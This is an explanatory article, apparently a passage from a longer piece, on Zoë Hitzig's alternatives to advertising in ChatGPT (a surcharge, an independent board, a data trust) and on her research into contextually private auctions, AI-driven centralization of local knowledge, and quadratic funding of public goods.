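OpenAI has therefore kept the promises that outsiders can check most easily, as Hitzig expected it would at first. The pressure she described has so far been modest. OpenAI's ads reached an annualized rate of $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the chief financial officer, put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November. An annualized rate scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates it. Even $3 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI projected as its total revenue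 for 2026.

AdExchanger reported in June that OpenAI had told investors to expect $100 billion within four years, apparently from advertising alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that OpenAI listed 63 countries for advertisers by 24 September, up from one in April. A real test of Hitzig's forecast will come if OpenAI earns so much from ads that it cannot afford to lose them.

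### Charging businesses more

Hitzig offered three alternatives, each addressing a different part of the commitment problem. With a cross-subsidy, OpenAI would no longer need advertisers' money, so it would gain less by breaking its promises. Independent oversight would make a breach easier to detect. Under a data trust, OpenAI would no longer decide what happens to users' data.

According to Ars Technica, Hitzig modeled the cross-subsidy on the universal service fund of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. Businesses that use AI for valuable work would pay extra so that others could use it for free. Phone companies pay a share of certain revenues into the FCC's fund, usually passing the charge on to customers, and the money pays for service in rural areas and for poor households.

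The fund has lasted since the 1990s because the law requires it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 2025. But its contribution rate rose from about 6% of the relevant revenue in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025, largely because that revenue shrank as people moved to services that do not pay in. A levy on AI would need a definition of "valuable work" that companies could not escape by relabelling what they sell.

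If OpenAI adopted the surcharge voluntarily, it would set the amount and could drop it at any time. Its business customers could also move to a rival that didn't charge one. The scheme would therefore bind OpenAI only if a legislature imposed it on the whole industry.

A surcharge to replace the ads would be cheapest to introduce now. If no customers left, a surcharge of roughly 10% on everything else OpenAI sells would replace ad revenue even at its Cyber Monday pace. The surcharge would be higher if only businesses paid it, as Hitzig proposes. If ads brought in $100 billion a year, that revenue would be very hard to replace.

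### A board with binding power

Her second proposal would allow advertising but give an independent body binding authority over how OpenAI uses conversations to target it. Ars Technica reports that she cited German codetermination as a partial precedent. Under that system, employees elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 workers. Shareholders can still outvote them, because the chair, whom shareholders in effect choose, can break a tie. A company cannot abolish the arrangement, although some have avoided it by adopting a European legal form before they grew large enough for it to apply.

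Users would be harder to represent than employees, who know one another and often have a union. When Facebook let its users vote on policy changes in 2012, fewer than 1% took part.

The closest example in the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust, initially worth $130 million. The company cannot take that money back, but it decides whether to provide more. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and has restored posts because of them.

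On general policy, however, Meta may ignore the board's advice. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board criticized the haste of these changes but could not reverse them. The board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment.

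A board for ChatGPT's ads would therefore need authority over general rules, where Meta's board is weakest, and the right to inspect OpenAI's systems. Formal authority may not be enough, though. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

A public regulator is harder for a company to ignore. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2023 that Meta's business interests did not justify personalized advertising without users' consent. Meta then made Europeans choose between consenting and paying, and in 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for this. The law did not end the practice quickly, but Meta could not withdraw from the law as it could from a promise.

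### Handing the data to a trust or cooperative

The third proposal would give control of users' data to a separate body with a legal duty to them. Hitzig's example, according to Ars Technica, is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015. People store encrypted health data with MIDATA and decide for each study whether researchers may use it. Members govern the cooperative, each with one vote, and an ethics council reviews the studies. MIDATA has supported research on subjects including pollen allergies and multiple sclerosis.

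MIDATA shows that the legal structure works, but on a very small scale compared with ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Its task is also easier, because a patient can keep a medical record in the cooperative's vault until a researcher asks for it. OpenAI has to process a conversation to answer it, so no trust could keep the conversation from the company. The trust could control only later uses, such as choosing ads, and would need auditors inside OpenAI to make sure the company respected its decisions.

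A trust for ChatGPT would also need funding. MIDATA charges research projects for using its platform. The trust could charge OpenAI a fixed fee or take a share of the advertising revenue, but with a share it would profit from approving more ads. Its trustees would owe a duty to users, who could sue them for neglecting it. OpenAI would owe users nothing new unless a law required it to take part or it signed a contract with the trust that it could not cancel alone.

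## Her economics of privacy, knowledge and public goods

Hitzig had studied the control of personal information for years before she suggested a trust for ChatGPT users' data. Her field is mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a chosen outcome. Economists in this field usually study how to get people to reveal what they know, and Hitzig also studies how much of that information the organizer needs.

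### Contextual privacy

Haupt and Hitzig (2021) motivate *Contextually Private Mechanisms* with a lawsuit in which Texas and other states alleged that Google persuaded advertisers to bid what an ad was really worth to them, only to "use advertisers' true value bids against them". Google allegedly used each advertiser's past bids to secretly set a personal minimum price for that advertiser.

An advertiser that bids $7 and loses should not incur a cost for having bid. But if Google now knows that this advertiser will pay $7, it can set a minimum of $6.50 next time, and the advertiser will pay $6.50 even if the next-highest bid is only $4. The states' account is an allegation, but the risk exists in any auction whose organizer keeps a record of losing bids.

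Haupt and Hitzig call a mechanism contextually private if whoever runs it learns only what is necessary to determine the outcome. In symbols, θᵢ is one person's private information, θ₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and φ is the rule that turns all this information into an outcome. If the organizer can tell θᵢ apart from another possible value θᵢ′ while everyone else's information stays the same, the definition requires that

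φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≠ φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ).

An auctioneer may learn that you bid $4 rather than $5 only if the difference changes who wins or what the winner pays.

Suppose Ann bids $10, Ben $7 and Cal $4 in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The auctioneer can start at $12, ask each bidder in turn whether they will pay that much, and lower the price by $1 each round. At $10 Ann says yes and the auction ends. The auctioneer has learned Ann's bid, which is the price, and that nobody bid more, which follows from her winning. Ben's and Cal's exact bids stay private.

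In a first-price auction, however, winners pay what they bid, so everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them and must guess what their rivals will do. A second-price auction removes this problem by charging the winner the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then determines whether they win but not what they pay, so they do best by bidding their true value. Truthful bidding also makes the bids valuable to an organizer who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's ad auction is reportedly also second-price, so its advertisers have the same reason for concern as Google's.

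With these bids, Ann wins a second-price auction and pays $7. The auctioneer usually starts at a low price and raises it, asking each bidder at every step whether their bid is higher. Cal drops out at $4, so the auctioneer learns Cal's exact bid, although Ann would still have paid $7 if Cal had bid $2 or $6. An auctioneer who happened to start at $7 could avoid this.

No sequence of yes-or-no questions to one bidder at a time avoids the problem for every possible set of bids. Suppose the auctioneer already knows that Ann bid $10 and that Ben and Cal each bid either $4 or $7. The price is $4 if both bid $4, and $7 otherwise. The auctioneer must question one of them first, without knowing what the other bid. If it starts with Cal and Ben bid $7, the price is $7 whatever Cal bid, so Cal gave up information that didn't affect the price. Starting with Ben causes the same problem if Cal bid $7.

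Haupt and Hitzig trace such failures to people who are collectively but not individually pivotal, able to change the outcome together but not alone. If Ben and Cal both bid $7, neither could lower the price by switching to $4 alone, but they could if both switched. In their *Supplemental Appendix*, they explain that voting has the same structure. When three people all vote yes, no one of them could have reversed the result alone, but any two could have.

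The remedy for the auction is to question the bidders as a group. The auctioneer raises the price and asks only, "Did exactly one of you bid more than this?" At $4, $5 and $6 the answer is no, because Ann and Ben both did. At $7 the answer is yes, so the price is $7. The auctioneer then asks who bid more than $7, and Ann claims the item. Nobody has revealed that Cal bid $4 or which of the losers bid $7. If the auctioneer asked how many bidders remained at each price, the answers would show that somebody had dropped out at $4. The method fails if the two highest bids are equal, because there is then no price that exactly one bidder exceeds.

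Group questions require a way to collect answers anonymously. Haupt and Hitzig describe a low-tech way to do this, using sealed envelopes with no names on them. They also suggest that Google could let advertisers bid anonymously and identify themselves only when they win. This would prevent Google from connecting a losing bid to a particular advertiser and raising that advertiser's minimum price.

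Cryptography could in principle hide more from the organizer. But it takes computing time, which matters in ad auctions that last a fraction of a second, and people may not trust a protection they don't understand. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages end to end.

The criterion is demanding even outside auctions. According to Haupt and Hitzig's poster *Contextual Privacy* (2022), it is met by serial dictatorship, in which people take turns choosing from whatever is left, but not by standard methods of matching students to schools. A student with low priority at every popular school may have to submit a full list of preferences even though it could not have changed where they ended up.

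Many useful rules have no contextually private procedure, so the latest version of the paper, which Haupt and Hitzig revised in December 2025, compares procedures by their privacy violations. A procedure is maximally contextually private if no other procedure for the same rule avoids some of its violations without adding new ones. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

Its main example is the ascending-join protocol, which runs second-price auctions by delaying questions. The auctioneer puts the bidders in a queue, questions only two at a time as the price rises, and brings in the next person when somebody drops out. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cal, and Cal's bid is $4, the auctioneer questions Ann and Ben until Ben drops out at $7. It then asks only whether Cal bid more than $7, so it never learns Cal's exact bid. If Cal is first in the queue, Cal drops out at $4 and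 the auctioneer learns the bid.

A related protocol works from the top down. It protects the privacy of all the losers and of winners whom the auctioneer questions late, but can expose what other winners were willing to pay. An organizer therefore has to decide whose privacy matters most.

### What OpenAI itself learns

Haupt and Hitzig wrote about auctions, matching and voting. Applying their criterion to ChatGPT's ads extends their work, and Hitzig is not known to have made that comparison.

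Unlike OpenAI's privacy promise, which limits what advertisers see, contextual privacy limits what the operator itself learns. An auction house could hide every bid from the public, keep a complete record of the bids, and use it to set each customer's minimum price the next year. It would keep a promise like OpenAI's but fail Haupt and Hitzig's test.

Protecting information from outsiders can even mean revealing more to the operator. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) finds that in auctions, hiding more from rival bidders means that the auctioneer learns more. With sealed bids, for instance, only the auctioneer sees the bids. ChatGPT's ads divide information similarly, with OpenAI seeing more about users than advertisers do.

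The comparison is strained because an auctioneer needs only a few facts, while a chatbot needs the conversation to answer. Almost any detail may improve the reply, so a rule that OpenAI learn only what the outcome requires would still let it process nearly everything.

The criterion is more useful for the separate decision about which ad to show. If someone asking for a recipe would see the same meal-kit ad with or without last month's chat about a divorce, the ad system does not need that chat. The stricter version of ChatGPT's ads described in Europe, which did not use memory, came closer to meeting the criterion than the American version.

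But contextual privacy takes the rule as given. Suppose OpenAI's rule is to show each person the ad they are most likely to click. If an old conversation about debt changes which ad that is, the conversation counts as necessary information. Haupt and Hitzig discuss an extreme case in which the winner of an auction pays a different amount for every possible combination of bids. Every detail of the bids then affects the outcome, so the auctioneer can learn everything without violating contextual privacy. An ad system that responded to every private detail would also satisfy contextual privacy, although Hitzig fears this kind of targeting most.

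European data protection law deals with part of this problem. Haupt and Hitzig compare their ranking of procedures to the law's principle of data minimization, which limits personal data to what an organization's purposes require. They also mention purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. That principle raises the question of whether OpenAI should use a conversation for advertising when the user started it to get an answer. Hitzig's proposals for an independent board or data trust would have someone other than OpenAI decide this.

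### AI and the use of local knowledge

In the Google case, information became a source of power once it passed from the people who held it to others. While at OpenAI, Hitzig explored a larger version of this problem with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

Their starting point is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that central planning cannot work well because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery and which supplier tends to run late. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can act on it but would struggle to write it down, and it may be out of date before it reaches a planner. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people on the spot, who can coordinate through prices.

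In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could weaken this case for decentralization by turning tacit local knowledge into data that others can use, and by letting a central office process far more information than human managers can. In slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) start from the principle "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." Hayek's solution was to leave decisions where the knowledge was, but AI makes it easier to move the knowledge to headquarters.

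The manager of one café in a chain might know that a nearby school's timetable brings a rush at 8:40 on weekdays but not in the holidays, which gives headquarters good reason to let that manager decide on staffing and stock. If an AI system can learn the pattern from sales records and cameras, headquarters no longer depends on the manager. It can also combine data from hundreds of cafés and find patterns that no single manager could see.

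The formal model uses a theory of ownership from the 1980s and 1990s. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns an asset decides in the situations the contract leaves out. Ownership therefore affects how much effort people put into making an asset more valuable, because an owner is better placed to keep the gains.

University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb sets out the model's assumptions in a published comment. According to Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI makes a manager's knowledge transferable. They also assume that headquarters' investment in AI and computing benefits the whole organization, while one manager's extra know-how may help only one outlet. Finally, they assume that pooling information produces more learning than keeping it in separate places. Under these conditions, it is more efficient for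 headquarters to own the information and make the decisions.

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that early evidence is largely consistent with this, though such trends can have other causes. They also see drawbacks to the greater efficiency. Concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power, and people have less reason to develop skills if someone else will capture the benefit. This weaker incentive might also limit centralization, since headquarters will eventually have less to capture if managers stop learning.

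Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralize power but argues that it could also decentralize it. Headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains for example, while much of a franchise's local work is already written down in a manual. AI might give an independent café owner the forecasting and stock control that once only a large chain could afford. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, and points to platforms such as Shopify, which give millions of small sellers sophisticated tools.

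He also observes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to AI would stay limited. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He doubts that conclusions about socialism and planned economies can be drawn from a model of one organization.

Goldfarb's objection shows that the result depends on whose knowledge AI makes easier to transfer. His point about access is less decisive, because a widely used technology can still be centrally controlled. Many ChatGPT users can now do work that once needed a specialist, but one company holds their conversations and decides what to do with them. Similarly, small sellers on a platform run their own businesses, but the platform sees everyone's sales and sets the rules. Goldfarb does say that competition among AI developers, and models that anyone can run, would limit this power.

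Hitzig's April 2026 talk on the concentration of power was planned as a discussion with Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor known for his work on how volunteers produce things like Wikipedia and free software without a central owner.

### Quadratic funding

Projects like these have trouble raising money because people can use them without paying. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept out. Each person is tempted to let others pay, so donations usually raise too little.

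Hitzig worked on this problem with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economist Glen Weyl. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, proposed that a sponsor top up private gifts according to a formula now known as quadratic funding. To find what a project receives, take the square root of each gift, add the roots together, and square the total:

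*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Here *F* is the project's funding and each *c* is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100. Donors give $100 in both cases, but the sponsor adds $9,900 to the project with broad support and nothing to the other.

The formula follows from a problem with ordinary gifts. A donor stops giving when another dollar for the project is worth less than a dollar to that donor personally, whatever it is worth to everyone else. Under quadratic funding, each extra dollar from donor *i* raises the project's funding by about √*F*/√*c*ᵢ. In the example with 100 donors, that is $100, so one more cent from any donor adds about a dollar to the project's funding.

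Let *v*ᵢ be the value to donor *i* of one more dollar of project funding. The donor keeps giving until *v*ᵢ × √*F*/√*c*ᵢ = 1, or √*c*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ√*F*. Adding this up across all donors gives √*F* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)√*F*, so the values must sum to 1. The project therefore grows until one more dollar of funding is worth one dollar to all the donors combined, which is the efficient amount.

This result assumes that donors act independently and out of self-interest, and that the sponsor has enough money. As *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) notes, the formula pays out more than donors put in whenever there are at least two donors. The sponsor's bill also rises quickly. Doubling the number of $1 donors to 200 would quadruple the project's funding to $40,000, of which the sponsor would have to provide $39,800.

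Buterin and colleagues therefore offered variations that limit the cost. If a sponsor could afford only a tenth of the $9,900, for example, the project with 100 donors would get $1,090. But another cent from a donor would then add only about 11 cents, so people would have less reason to give. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency quadratic funding loses when the sponsor's money is limited. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) studies how to divide a fixed pool among projects.

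Fraud is a more basic weakness. Someone who splits a gift equally among *n* fake accounts multiplies the payout by *n*, so one person with $100 can pose as 100 donors of $1 and raise the payout from $100 to $10,000. If that person also controls the project, they gain $9,900 of the sponsor's money. Checking identities would stop this, but it would not stop 100 real people from agreeing to fund one another's projects and share the proceeds. Buterin and colleagues recognized the risk of collusion from the start and proposed variations to reduce it.

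Identity checks also raise the privacy problem again, because the sponsor needs to know only that donors are different people, not who they are. In 2024 Hitzig helped write a proposal for "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing their identity. An anonymous auction needs something similar, or one bidder could answer the group questions several times.

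Press reports of Hitzig's essay do not include quadratic funding among the alternatives to advertising they describe, and it would be a poor way to pay for free access to ChatGPT. The chatbot is not a public good in the economic sense, because OpenAI can easily exclude people who don't pay and every answer uses computing power. Quadratic funding would be better suited to independent audits of ChatGPT's ads, since anyone can use the published findings and few people would pay for an audit individually.
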